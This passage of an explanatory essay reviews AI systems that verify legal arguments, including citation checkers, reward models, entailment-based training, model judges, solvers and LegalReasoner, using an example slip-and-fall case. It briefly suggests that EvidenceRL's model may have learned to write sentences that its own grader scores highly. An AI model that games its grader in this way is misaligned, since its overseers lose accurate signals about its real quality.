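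GANDR also answered more accurately than the other systems in the test, scoring 70.8% on a strict measure against 59.5% for the best competitor. The measure requires a correct conclusion and citations to passages the system actually retrieved, but it does not check whether those passages support the claims. The audit did not cause GANDR's lead, because the system accepted 98.6% of its first drafts after a simple format check, regardless of the Critic's assessment. When the researchers made acceptance depend on the audit instead, repeated rewriting made the answers worse and the score fell to 48.1%. The audit is therefore best used as a guide for a human reader.

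### Reward models and the four support labels

Franzone and colleagues worked on a reward model, a related tool that scores whole answers so that developers can train other models or choose between them. They started with 100 expert-written questions about a guide to criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they made six sets of passages, three with the passage that answers it and three without. Four models answered from each set, giving 2,400 answers, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them.

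The labels for support are clearer than those in most tools:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | The passages support the main conclusion and every other important claim |
| Partially supported | They support the main conclusion, but not some other important claim |
| Unsupported | They don't support the main conclusion, even if they support related claims |
| Contradicted | They conflict with the main conclusion or another important claim |

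The instructions also include the rule "Topical overlap alone is not support." If a passage says that a tenant may end a lease only after giving written notice, an answer that repeats this is fully supported. If the answer adds that the landlord must pay damages, it is only partially supported. An answer claiming that the tenant needs no notice is contradicted.

The researchers then paired better answers with worse ones and trained small models to score the better one higher. When the passages didn't contain the answer, the better response was to decline. The best model, Ministral-8B, chose correctly in 59.3% of pairs before training and 84.9% afterwards. Much of that gain came from correcting a flaw in the data. Refusals were usually much shorter than answers, so a model could choose by length. Accuracy was 61.9% after training on the original legal pairs and 81.8% after training on versions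 rewritten to similar lengths.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the model can recognise support. Of the 280 pairs kept out of training, 242 tested whether to answer at all, and only 24 tested how well the passages supported the answer. On a separate general benchmark, training raised the model's accuracy on support from 74% to 80% for question answering but left it at 56.8% for summaries, where guessing would give 50%. The model improved far more at preferring a refusal when the passages were insufficient, from 30% to 78%.

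No legal expert checked the labels. Three more models labelled the same answers, and any two of the four models agreed on support 84.3% of the time. But most answers were fully supported, so chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. The models agreed much more closely on whether an answer was correct or complete. As with GANDR, the source was a legal text, and nobody has shown that the training carries over to testimony.

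### EvidenceRL trains the writer

A checker's scores can also help train the model that writes the argument. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight answers to each question and scored them for format, correctness and support from the evidence, with double weight on support. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

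The support score comes from an entailment model:

Support = probability of entailment − probability of contradiction

If the entailment model gives a sentence a 70% chance of following from the passage and a 10% chance of contradicting it, the score is 0.6. Scores above 0.5 count as supported.

The paper covers both medicine and law, but its limitations section mentions only a biomedical entailment model, which scored the medical answers. According to the appendix, the researchers used nli-deberta-v3-large for law, a general-purpose model trained on everyday English, because they could find no public model trained for legal text.

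The legal data were multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam, each with a legal passage that supports the right answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers with supported reasoning rose from 32.8% (22 of 67) before training to 67.6% (48 of 71) after it. Correct answers whose reasoning contradicted the passage fell from 12.8% of all questions to 4.3%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. The paper gives the test set as 173 questions, but its percentages fit 117.

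The same entailment model provided the training signal and graded the legal results, so the trained model may partly have learned to write sentences that this grader scores highly. Tamo and colleagues regraded only the medical results with a different entailment model, and the gains there were smaller but held up. The legal answers still had a low average score after training, 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The supported share looks better because it depends on the strongest score, so one well-supported sentence may be enough for an answer to count as supported.

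A bigger problem for arguments about evidence is that the legal score compares each sentence of reasoning with the legal passage, not with the facts in the question. A correct statement of what the defendant did may therefore score near zero, while repeating the rule scores well. Someone could train a model on witness statements in the same way, but the paper includes no such experiment.

### How far to trust a model as judge

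All three projects depend on one model judging another's text. The clearest warning about this is *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study in which three models took the exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes about public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using the committee's criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

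| Draft by | Committee, total (of 100) | GPT-4o, total (of 100) | Committee, analysis of facts (of 30) | GPT-4o, analysis of facts (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 8 | 27 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 4 | 25 |

The pass mark was 50, and GPT-4o would have passed all three drafts. It gave similar scores to the best draft and one that the committee found barely coherent. For the use of legal provisions, it gave each draft 28 points out of 30, while the committee gave each zero. GPT-4o and the committee agreed fairly well on style. The committee members admitted that the drafts had impressed them too, until they read the reasoning closely.

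The study used only three texts and one judge model from 2024, and marking a whole judgment is much harder than deciding whether page 12 mentions staff. Model judges have done better on narrower tasks. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model compared answers about statutes with an official answer and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. When it was wrong, it nearly always erred by being too strict, which is safer for a checker than being too lenient. In the GANDR study, Claude Opus 4.7 also marked answers much as the two annotators did when it was given the correct answer.

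Agreement with legal experts is weaker on facts and reasons. Yang and colleagues compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 Chinese appeal cases. The correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.77 for whether the verdict was right but only 0.45 for whether the facts were consistent. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages taken from human rights cases supported the outcome and were sufficient to explain it. At best they reached fair agreement with a legal expert, and that result is uncertain because the test used only 30 documents.

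Using several models as judges doesn't solve the problem if they share the same tendencies. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored how comprehensive an analysis was. They agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average (0.16 to 0.33). The correlation was weak partly because the humans hardly agreed among themselves, so no judge could match their average closely. Correlation also depends heavily on which humans do the rating. In Narayanan's *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one model's scores for 1,600 general summaries correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but almost not at all with five crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries.

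The choice of model also matters. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), GPT-4o agreed less with Chinese legal experts than the much smaller Qwen3-32B did. The more recent *BenGER* (2026), from Germany, found that a model judge's marks for legal exam answers were on average almost identical to the mean of several human reviewers, who often differed widely among themselves. But when compared with the expert who had set the questions, GPT-5.4-mini was good enough to stand in for a reviewer on answers written by people but not on answers written by models. The result on model-written answers is the relevant one for checking briefs that a model wrote.

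A law firm therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from a paper applies to its own files. Its lawyers would need to label a sample of claims, including some that the checker passed, and compare their labels with the checker's results.

### What 90% accuracy means for the reviewer

Even a good checker produces many false alarms if most claims are sound. Take a hypothetical brief with 200 claims, of which 10 are unsupported, and a checker that is right 90% of the time on both kinds:

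| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Supported claims | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The checker catches 9 of the 10 unsupported claims but also flags 19 supported ones, so only 9 of its 28 flags (32%) are correct. This is consistent with the 90% because there are 19 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so even a small error rate on the supported claims produces more flags than the unsupported claims do. In GANDR's sample, 80% of the flags were correct, partly because two thirds of the claims were doubtful.

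The checker still saves a lot of time. If a lawyer needs three minutes to compare one claim with its source, checking all 200 takes ten hours, while checking only the 28 flagged claims takes 84 minutes. But a lawyer who finds nothing wrong with two flags out of three may start to dismiss flags too quickly. Improving the checker's accuracy on supported claims would reduce this risk most. If it were right about 98% of them, it would raise only about four false alarms, and roughly 70% of its flags would be correct.

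One unsupported claim also remains among the 172 that passed. It may not matter if it concerns the colour of the tiles, but if it is an invented witness, as in *Sandoval*, the lawyer could be fined and the client could lose the brief. It makes sense for a person to check every claim that an element depends on, flagged or not, and use the flags to decide what else to read.

### Evidence the argument never cites

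Adding more citations or a better entailment model won't change this. A checker has to start from the fact list and look for entries that conflict with a claim in the argument or weaken one of its links. In the shopper's list, entry 7 (the customer's puddle) already refers to entry 12 (the cleaner's testimony). Whenever a step cites entry 7, a program can follow that reference and check whether the argument addresses entry 12. If nobody recorded the conflict, a model has to search the whole list for it and may miss it.

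## Checking that the facts are relevant and sufficient in law

In *So Kai Wing*, the Hong Kong claim about a fall in a lift lobby, nobody disputed that there was water on the floor after the accident, but the plaintiff still lost. According to DCC's *Hong Kong Court finds plaintiff unable to prove liability*, the judge refused to infer from the later water, or from the fall itself, that the floor had been wet beforehand. A draft that said "There was water on the lobby floor" and cited the right page would have passed every citation check without showing that the floor was wet before the fall, which the plaintiff had to prove.

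After confirming that a fact is in the record, a checker still has to decide, as a matter of law, whether it bears on a point that matters to the outcome and whether the facts together prove that point.

### Relevance and sufficiency

Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable and that fact is "of consequence in determining the action". Ms Chen, who sued Hong Kong's metro company after a fall at Kowloon Tong station, worked as an editor. Her job has no bearing on whether the floor was wet, but it might matter to how much pay she lost. Because an entry in the fact list can be relevant to one issue and not to another, a checker can't label it once for the whole case.

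Sufficiency requires more than relevance, and American procedure has two levels of it. Under Rule 50 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may take an issue away from the jury if a reasonable jury would have no "legally sufficient evidentiary basis" to find for a party. Evidence can meet that standard and still fail to persuade the jurors. A lawyer trying to get past summary judgment needs to know whether a jury *could* find the fact, while a lawyer advising on settlement needs to know whether it probably *would*. If a checker reports only "sufficient", the lawyer can't tell which of the two is meant.

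Whether facts are relevant and sufficient depends on the legal rule being applied. In the Caribbean Court of Justice's *Sandy Lane Hotel Co. Ltd. v Sonia Eversley* (2025), a marble door frame fell on a hotel housekeeper. The trial judge rejected her claim that the hotel had breached an occupier's duty to visitors, because the hotel had reasonably left the frame's installation to a contractor. But an employer can't delegate its duty to provide a safe workplace, and she won on that ground with the same evidence. Two appeal courts upheld the result.

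### A procedure for each element

The checker starts from the rule, before looking at the draft.

1. Write out each element as a separate question, and do the same for any defence.
2. Go through the whole fact list and put each entry's number under every element it bears on, for or against. One entry may help a party on one element and hurt it on another.
3. Name the party with the burden of proof on each element, and the standard.
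4. Mark the element as met, unproved or open.

A point is "unproved" when all the evidence has been considered and falls short, so the party with the burden loses on it. It is "open" when the answer depends on something nobody has read or obtained yet. A model that confuses the two may concede an element when it should have asked for missing evidence, such as CCTV footage.

Working through the whole list also reveals evidence that the draft ignored. An entry that doesn't fit under any element can usually stay out of the argument, but it should remain on the list in case the legal theory changes.

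### The elements in *Chen v. MTR*

Hong Kong's Occupiers Liability Ordinance requires an occupier to take reasonable care that visitors are reasonably safe. *Slip and fall accident*, on the public legal information site CLIC, explains that the injured person must prove negligence on the balance of probability. The occupier has no absolute duty to keep the floor clean and dry at all times, but it must have a reasonable cleaning system and take reasonable steps to see that the cleaning is done properly.

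Sorted by element, the 13 entries from the fact list look like this:

| Question | Entries for Ms Chen | Entries for MTR | Who must prove it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the floor wet where she fell? | 2 (her allegation); 9 or 10, whichever witness saw water | 3 (dry weather); 12 (no recorded spill); the other witness | Ms Chen | Open |
| Did MTR fail to take reasonable care? | 4 (rush-hour crowd); 6, if inspections were two hours apart | 6 (regular inspections); 7 (CCTV coverage); 8 (signs); 11 (cleaning 30 minutes earlier) | Ms Chen | Open |
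| Did that failure cause her injuries? | 1 (the fall); 13 (her allegation) | None | Ms Chen | Open |
| Can MTR rely on having hired a contractor? | None | 5 (the contractor) | MTR, since the party raising a defence normally has to prove it | Open |

Entries 2 and 13 are allegations and don't count as proof. If the file contained only these entries, the first three answers would become "unproved" and Ms Chen would lose. The court did dismiss her claim, but that doesn't confirm the table, because the judge had evidence that isn't in the list.

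Dry weather helps MTR on the first question, because passengers were not bringing in rain, but it may hurt MTR on the second. In *Laverton v Kiapasha*, an English case about a takeaway shop, Lady Justice Hale distinguished greasy spills, which a shopkeeper should deal with straight away, from rainwater on a wet night, which nobody can keep out completely. If there was water in the station on a dry day, MTR can't argue that rain made it unavoidable.

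Entry 6 shows only that MTR had a system, and courts often want evidence that the system was working on the day. At Sandy Lane, the hotel's witnesses described checklists and several layers of inspection, but neither could show that anyone had checked room 417, and this counted against the hotel. One of the five appeal judges, Justice Barrow, disagreed, relying on a presumption that a long-standing practice continues unless someone proves otherwise. MTR is better placed than the hotel because its records show a cleaning that morning, although the list doesn't give the location.

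Entry 8 also needs more detail about the warning signs. CLIC's *What is the standard of care?* notes that a warning helps the occupier only if it is enough to make the visitor reasonably safe. Entry 8 could describe either a permanent "mind your step" notice by the escalator or a yellow sign beside the puddle.

CLIC's *Can an occupier avoid liability* lists three conditions for the contractor defence. MTR must have acted reasonably in giving the work to a contractor, in satisfying itself that the contractor was competent, and in checking that the work was properly done. Entry 5 is relevant only to the first condition. The defence also concerns faulty work by the contractor. It might apply if the cleaners left the floor wet, but if a passenger spilled a drink and MTR's own inspectors missed it, the contractor's work may be unrelated to the accident.

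On the injuries, *So Kai Wing* shows that agreed expert evidence can be insufficient. Both sides' medical experts thought the fall had caused, or at least could have caused, the plaintiff's slipped disc. They apparently relied on a doctor's report written almost two and a half years later, which recorded pain in the left leg. The original treatment notes recorded complaints about the right side until nine days after the scan. The judge preferred the notes and found that the fall had not caused the disc injury. A checker should therefore look for Ms Chen's first treatment records before accepting any later summary of her back and knee injuries.

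### *Ward v Tesco* and the unexplained spill

Often nobody knows how a spill got on the floor or how long it was there. The best-known English decision on this problem is *Ward v Tesco Stores* (1976), which Deka Chambers' *Ward v Tesco Stores revisited* (2023) discusses in detail. May Ward slipped on yoghurt in a Tesco supermarket in Liverpool that had about ten spills a week. Staff swept the floor five or six times a day, but Tesco couldn't show when they had last cleaned it before the accident.

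The Court of Appeal decided for Mrs Ward by two to one. Lord Justice Lawton reasoned that such accidents don't ordinarily happen if staff deal with spills as soon as they occur, so Tesco had to offer some explanation. He called this burden "evidential, not probative", meaning that Tesco had to produce evidence to answer the inference of negligence, but Mrs Ward still had to prove her case. According to Lord Justice Megaw, Tesco could have escaped liability by showing that the accident was at least equally likely to have happened under a proper system. Lord Justice Ormerod dissented because another customer might have dropped the yoghurt moments earlier, in which case no reasonable system would have prevented the fall.

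Ormerod's objection is a good one, and later courts have often accepted a similar one where spills are rare. The Court of Appeal declined to apply *Ward* to an office staircase or to hotel steps, but did apply it to a busy cruise-ship restaurant, where everyone agreed that staff should remove spills almost instantly. In the same year as *Ward*, the High Court of Australia rejected a similar claim about a grape on a shop floor because there was no evidence of how long it had been there. Deka, a set of barristers' chambers, concludes that *Ward* creates no general rule for slipping claims. In Hong Kong, CLIC's *Proof of breach* says that the wider principle, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), allows a court to infer negligence without reversing the legal burden of proof.

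*Ward* would not help Ms Chen prove that the floor was wet. In that case nobody doubted that there was yoghurt on Tesco's floor, but MTR disputes that there was any water. If the judge believed the witness who saw the water, MTR could then have to explain, under *Ward*, why its staff had not removed it.

How long the water had been there is the fact most likely to decide that question. In *Knight v Rentokil Initial Facilities Services* (2008), a passenger slipped on water near a luggage carousel at Stansted Airport. The trial judge found that the water had been there for about twenty minutes, and that in such a crowded hall staff needed to spot a spill within five or ten. She held the cleaning company liable even though she thought its system was good, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. If CCTV showed a passenger spilling a drink at Kowloon Tong at 8.35, Ms Chen could argue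 that MTR did worse than the cleaning company in *Knight*. If it showed the spill at 8.59, her claim would probably fail, since hardly any system could have caught it. Hong Kong judges may also be less demanding than the judge in *Knight*. In the cinema case that Mondaq reports, the court held that the owner did not have to post cleaners at each toilet to mop up water as it appeared.

Without footage, the time of the last cleaning gives a rough idea of how long the water had been there. Suppose the floor was dry at 8.30, someone spilled water at a random moment before the fall at nine, and nobody removed it. The chance that the water had been there for more than ten minutes is 20/30, or 67%. If the last cleaning was two hours before the fall, the chance rises to 110/120, or 92%. But in a rush-hour crowd, somebody would probably have slipped on an old puddle or reported it, so an unreported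 puddle is more likely to be fresh than these figures suggest.

### When each element is likely but both together are not

Suppose a judge thinks it 70% likely that the floor was wet and 70% likely that MTR's inspections were inadequate. Each is more likely than not. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Ms Chen would then win on both elements even though it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is false. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed it in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

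Courts generally avoid multiplying the elements' probabilities by deciding one element at a time. Under the binary approach Lord Hoffmann described in *In re B*, a fact counts as 1 once the court has found it, so two proved elements give 1 × 1. Multiplying would also make a claim harder to prove merely because its rule has more parts. With four independent elements, a plaintiff would have to prove each to a probability of about 84% to keep the combined probability above 50%.

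Scholars disagree about whether this practice makes sense. Kevin Clermont, in *Death of Paradox* (2013), argues that ordinary probability is the wrong logic for standards of proof, and that a combined claim is as strong as its weakest element, here 70%. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019), argue that courts compare the parties' explanations as wholes. In the example, Ms Chen's account, in which both elements are true, has a probability of 49%. The two accounts in which only one element is true have 21% each, and the one in which neither is true has 9%. Hers is the most likely single account, but the other three total 51%, so the result may depend on whether MTR can rely on all three together.

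The independence assumption is also often wrong. If a wet floor makes it 80% likely that the inspections were inadequate, the joint probability is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The checker should therefore assess each element assuming the earlier ones are true.

It should then follow the courts and mark each element separately, without rejecting an argument because the product of their probabilities falls below half. But if several elements are close, it should warn the lawyer, who may need the product to value a settlement. A lawyer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the judge will accept each of two independent elements has only about an even chance of winning. A model that gives a percentage should make clear whether it is predicting the judge's decision, as the lawyer is here, or estimating how likely a fact is, as the judge was with the 70% about the floor.

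### Checking relevance after each search

In *LawThinker*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a legal agent that checks its work after every search. When the agent lacks some legal knowledge, it looks up a statute, an earlier case or a rule of procedure. The controlling software then automatically starts a verifier, which is the same language model with a different prompt. The verifier receives the agent's latest reasoning, the search result and the earlier dialogue. It can look up the exact text of a statute, check whether the statute fits the facts, or check whether the agent is following the correct procedure. The agent then decides whether to continue, revise its reasoning or search again.

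The relevance check compares the facts with the four elements of a crime in Chinese law: the offender, the interest harmed, the state of mind and the act. This comparison is close to the procedure above, but the software doesn't guarantee it. The software always starts the verifier, which chooses its own tools and may look up the statute's wording without comparing it with the facts.

The verifier also runs only when the agent searches. The paper defines a step as the reasoning that leads up to one search, so under this design the verifier doesn't check anything the agent writes after its last search. That would often include the passage where the agent applies the law to the facts and reaches a conclusion. An inference like "cleaners came at 8.30, so the floor was dry" needs no search, so it wouldn't trigger the verifier by itself.

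The researchers tested the system on J1-EVAL, a set of 508 simulated legal situations in China, from answering questions to running a trial. They report gains of 24% over models working without tools and 11% over methods that follow a fixed workflow, both measured in percentage points against the group's average. The first group includes several much smaller models. The system runs on Qwen3-32B, and its gain over that model alone is about 12 points. The researchers also compared it with Search-o1, which uses the same model and searches as it reasons but has no separate verifier.

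| Score (out of 100) | Qwen3-32B alone | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of complaints | 71.4 | 53.3 | 87.7 |
| Format of defence documents | 30.8 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| Reasoning in civil judgments | 35.7 | 36.3 | 44.0 |
| Statutes cited in civil judgments | 17.3 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Correct criminal charge | 69.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Statutes cited in criminal judgments | 33.9 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
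| Average of all 15 scores | 46.0 | 48.8 | 57.8 |

More than half of LawThinker's lead over Search-o1 comes from the two format scores. It leads by only one or two points on the statutes cited, where checking the law against the facts should help most. When Yang and colleagues ran the system without the verifier, performance fell in all six types of task. But removing the verifier removed every check at once, including the one for document format, so we can't tell from this test how much the relevance check contributed.

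### What a logic solver can guarantee

In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a conventional program for part of this check. In their system, L4L, a language model translates Chinese criminal statutes into logical conditions, which the researchers test on decided cases. For a new case, one agent extracts facts with instructions to maximise conviction, and another with instructions to maximise acquittal. A further model turns each version into a fixed set of fields, such as the type and weight of a drug. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then tests the facts against the statutes. Finally, a model acting as judge writes the verdict.

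The solver applies the translated statute to the extracted facts without logical errors, but it can't check whether those facts match the case file. In the paper's example, Gong Qiang hands over 10 grams of MDMA, but both agents record 6 grams. The mistake is harmless because either amount is well below the 20-gram threshold for a heavier sentence. If the true amount had been 22 grams and both agents had recorded 18, the solver would have followed the statute correctly but reached the wrong sentencing range. The agents' opposing instructions did produce different views of Gong's role (organiser or intermediary), but they didn't reveal the error in the amount, because both agents made it.

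There is a subtler limit in what the solver tests. L4L accepts a provision if its conditions are *consistent* with the facts, and a condition can be consistent with the facts without being proved by them. Take the facts that the station floor was dry at 8.30 and that Ms Chen slipped on water at nine. The condition "the water had been there for more than ten minutes" is consistent with them, since someone might have spilled it at 8.40. So is its opposite, since the spill might have happened at 8.55. To test sufficiency, a solver has to try both:

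| Can the condition be true? | Can it be false? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The facts establish the condition |
| No | Yes | The facts rule it out |
| Yes | Yes | Someone has to weigh the evidence |

Most disputes about evidence belong in the last row, because witnesses and records rarely exclude every other possibility. L4L can mark some points as unknown, such as an earlier conviction for which there is no evidence, but it fills other gaps with default values, such as recording a missing age as 18 or over. That may be a reasonable guess for most defendants, but it treats the age as established when there is no evidence of it.

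The solver improved the results, though less than the paper's ablation suggests. Without the solver, the system's F1 score for identifying specific offences fell from 78.99 to 61.01. But GPT-5.2, the model L4L runs on, scored 75.53 on its own, so the full system added about 3.5 points. L4L made fewer false identifications than GPT-5.2 alone but missed slightly more provisions that applied. When the researchers changed facts in short case descriptions, L4L identified 62.56% of the resulting changes in the applicable law, compared with 59.63% for GPT-5.2 alone. They attribute most of the remaining errors to fact extraction.

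### Deciding which differences matter

Applying *Ward* to *Chen* meant deciding which differences between the cases mattered. The important difference is that Tesco accepted there had been a spill, not that one case involved yoghurt and the other water. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make such judgements, using the same trade secret factors as the earlier experiment on invented facts.

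In this scheme, a distinction is a difference that makes a precedent a worse match for the current case. Suppose the plaintiff won the precedent, in which the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but the current defendant signed none. The plaintiff can *downplay* this difference if another fact in the current case serves the same purpose, for example that the defendant knew the information was confidential. If no fact does, the defendant can *emphasise* the difference. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it. The prompt contained a diagram showing which facts support which legal concerns, and how strongly. Weak support doesn't count if a fact for the other side bears strongly on the same concern.

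Zhang and colleagues generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case:

- All six models listed every distinction correctly, scoring 100%.
- Asked whether one given distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed, the five reasoning models scored between 64.82% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92.09% (GPT-5).
- Asked to find all the significant distinctions, they scored between 11.46% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 33.99% (Qwen3-thinking). Qwen3 without written reasoning scored zero.

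The last task was harder partly because the scoring gave no credit for a list with any mistakes. Qwen3-thinking judged individual distinctions correctly 78.66% of the time. If a pair of cases had four distinctions, as in the paper's worked example, it would get all four right about 38% of the time (0.7866^4), not far above its actual score of 33.99%. The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 72%, but it scored lower than Qwen3-thinking, so it must have had some further difficulty combining the steps.

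The models also tended to write more reasoning when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The researchers suggest that the models get stuck in unproductive reasoning, but harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Either way, it may be useful to have a person review steps with unusually long reasoning.

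All the models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. As in the earlier experiment, the models received the facts already labelled, this time with a diagram of what each fact supported. The correct answers came from a simple program that applied the written rules. A system that has its facts in this form could use that program instead of a language model. Somebody would still have to draw the diagram, and in *Chen* that would mean deciding how strongly a cleaning half an hour earlier supports the claim that MTR took reasonable care.

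## Finding the faulty steps and revising them

When a step fails a check, someone has to find the error and correct it without damaging the rest of the argument. LegalReasoner, the system that Shi and colleagues applied to Ms Chen's fall, does both automatically. One of its correction methods is called fact tracking.

### How LegalReasoner works

The system uses two separately trained copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. The Reasoner writes the argument and the Verifier scores it. They start from the plaintiff's claim and a description of the facts:

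1. The Reasoner lists the disputes that will decide the case.
2. It reasons about them one step at a time.
3. The Verifier scores each step.
4. If the score is below 0.5, the Verifier also names the type of error.
5. The system corrects the step with a method designed for that type, then continues.
6. At the end, the Reasoner decides for or against the plaintiff.

One training case shows what the first stage produces. The liquidator of a failed shirt manufacturer, Union (V-Tex), asked a Hong Kong court to undo the sale of the company's quota for 330,000 shirts. An associated company had bought the quota for $5,500, although two experts valued it at $50,000 to $55,000. The two central disputes are whether the companies dealt at arm's length and whether the price was a gross undervalue. The court let the sale stand.

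Shi and colleagues collected 185,495 Hong Kong judgments from 1900 to 2023 and kept 58,130 that contained everything they needed. GPT-4 extracted the claim, facts, disputes, reasoning and outcome from each. The researchers trained the system on half of these cases and tested it on 40%.

### Three scores for each step

To train the Verifier, the researchers needed a large number of steps that already had scores. They produced the scores automatically, from three measures:

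- **Correctness:** whether the step agrees with the facts and follows legal logic.
- **Progressiveness:** whether it moves the reasoning towards the final judgment.
- **Potential:** how often an argument that continues from this step reaches the court's actual decision.

GPT-4 gives the first two scores after comparing the step with the facts, the court's reasoning and the judgment. For the third, a model completes the argument N times from that point:

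Potential = completions that reach the court's decision / N

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a step scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.7 for progressiveness. Its potential is 0.33 because only one of three completions matches the court's decision. The step fails because its lowest score is below the threshold of 0.5, although the average of the three, 0.61, would pass. The system uses the lowest score because an average could hide the fault in a step that moves the argument along well but is based on a false fact.

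Nobody can calculate potential for a new case, because the court hasn't decided it yet. The Verifier therefore learns to predict the scores from the text of the argument. Training adjusts it to reduce this quantity:

Loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here y is the automatic score and r is the Verifier's prediction. If y is 0.33, a prediction of 0.33 gives a loss of 0.63, while a prediction of 0.9 gives 1.58. Training therefore moves the Verifier's predictions towards the automatic scores, including any that are wrong.

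### Eight types of error

Legal experts helped Shi and colleagues define the error types and a correction method for each:

| Error | How the system corrects it |
|---|---|
| Misapplied legal principle | Look up statutes and precedents, then check each element against them |
| Discrepancy between facts and reasoning | Fact tracking |
| Faulty evidence chain | Trace every cited item and examine how the items fit together |
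| Unaddressed key dispute | List all the disputes and check that the reasoning covers each one |
| Wrong scope of compensation | Split the sum into parts, recalculate them with a program and compare similar cases |
| Wrong division of joint liability | Look up the rules and work out each party's role |
| Unenforceable judgment | Look up the enforcement rules and suggest an order that someone can carry out |
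| Sentencing bias | Compare guidelines and similar cases, and weigh aggravating and mitigating factors |

A discrepancy between facts and reasoning occurs when a step reaches a conclusion that the facts contradict or don't sufficiently support. The usual causes are overlooked evidence, unfounded assumptions and selective reading. Fact tracking links the step to the case materials, checks that the facts there are relevant and sufficient, and revises the step to match them.

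An evidence chain can be faulty even when the record contains every item in it. The correction method checks whether each item is credible and relevant, and whether the items are consistent with one another. In the Sacco and Vanzetti trial, fact tracking could confirm that Pelser said he saw Sacco from the window. Examining the evidence chain should also reveal a colleague's statement that Pelser was under a workbench at the time.

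Both methods depend on a language model following instructions. In LegalReasoner, the model can check a step only against the description of the facts, because the system has no access to testimony or exhibits. A lawyer with a numbered fact list can follow the same procedure and also check each entry against the original page.

### What the corrections added

Shi and colleagues measured how often the system's decision for or against the plaintiff matched the court's. They also tested it on Chinese criminal cases and ran it again without some of its parts:

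| Version | Hong Kong cases (%) | Chinese cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.27 | 76.95 |
| Without the facts strategy | 78.83 | 75.83 |
| Without the evidence-chain strategy | 78.91 | 75.91 |
| Without the key-disputes strategy | 78.32 | 75.32 |
| Without the legal-principle strategy | 77.15 | 74.15 |
| Without any verification or correction | 74.49 | 71.00 |

Verification and correction together added 5.78 points on the Hong Kong cases, or about 1,340 of some 23,250 test cases. Removing only the facts strategy lowered the score by 1.44 points, or about 335 cases. That drop is too large to attribute to sampling error, but it is less than half of the legal-principle strategy's contribution.

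Removing the eight strategies one at a time causes losses that add up to 10.78 points, nearly twice the 5.78 points lost by removing them all together. Some cases probably need several corrections, so leaving out any one of them produces the wrong result. The 1.44 points lost by removing the facts strategy are therefore not its share of the 5.78.

For six of the eight strategies, the Hong Kong score is exactly 3.00 points higher than the Chinese one. Two separate sets of cases would rarely produce that pattern by chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the results for individual strategies are weaker evidence than the size of the test sets suggests.

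An 80% agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because the system chooses between only two answers. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, reached 77.15% on the Hong Kong cases without this correction process. On the more detailed task of reproducing the individual parts of the court's judgment, LegalReasoner covered 64.59%, compared with 56.47% without verification and correction.

Much of the benefit doesn't require a specially trained verifier. When a prompted model replaced it, agreement was 78.12% or 78.40%, depending on the method, so about two thirds of the gain remained. Correcting one argument also worked better than writing ten and having a legal verifier choose the best, an approach that reached 76.82% agreement.

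### How often the verifier is right

To test the Verifier itself, Shi and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand. It judged 85.7% of them correctly and identified the right type of error 81.5% of the time. The steps came from the training portion of the data, so the Verifier may do worse on new cases. The sample is also small, so the true rate of correct judgments could be anywhere from about 79% to 90% due to sampling error alone.

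An argument has many steps, so these errors accumulate. If the Verifier judges ten steps, and each judgement has an independent 85.7% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.857^10 ≈ 0.21

In about four out of five such arguments, the Verifier would misjudge at least one step, either by passing a faulty one or by rejecting a sound one. Its mistakes may not be independent. If they cluster in difficult cases, the Verifier will check more arguments without a mistake but make several mistakes in the difficult ones.

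### Why agreeing with the court is not enough

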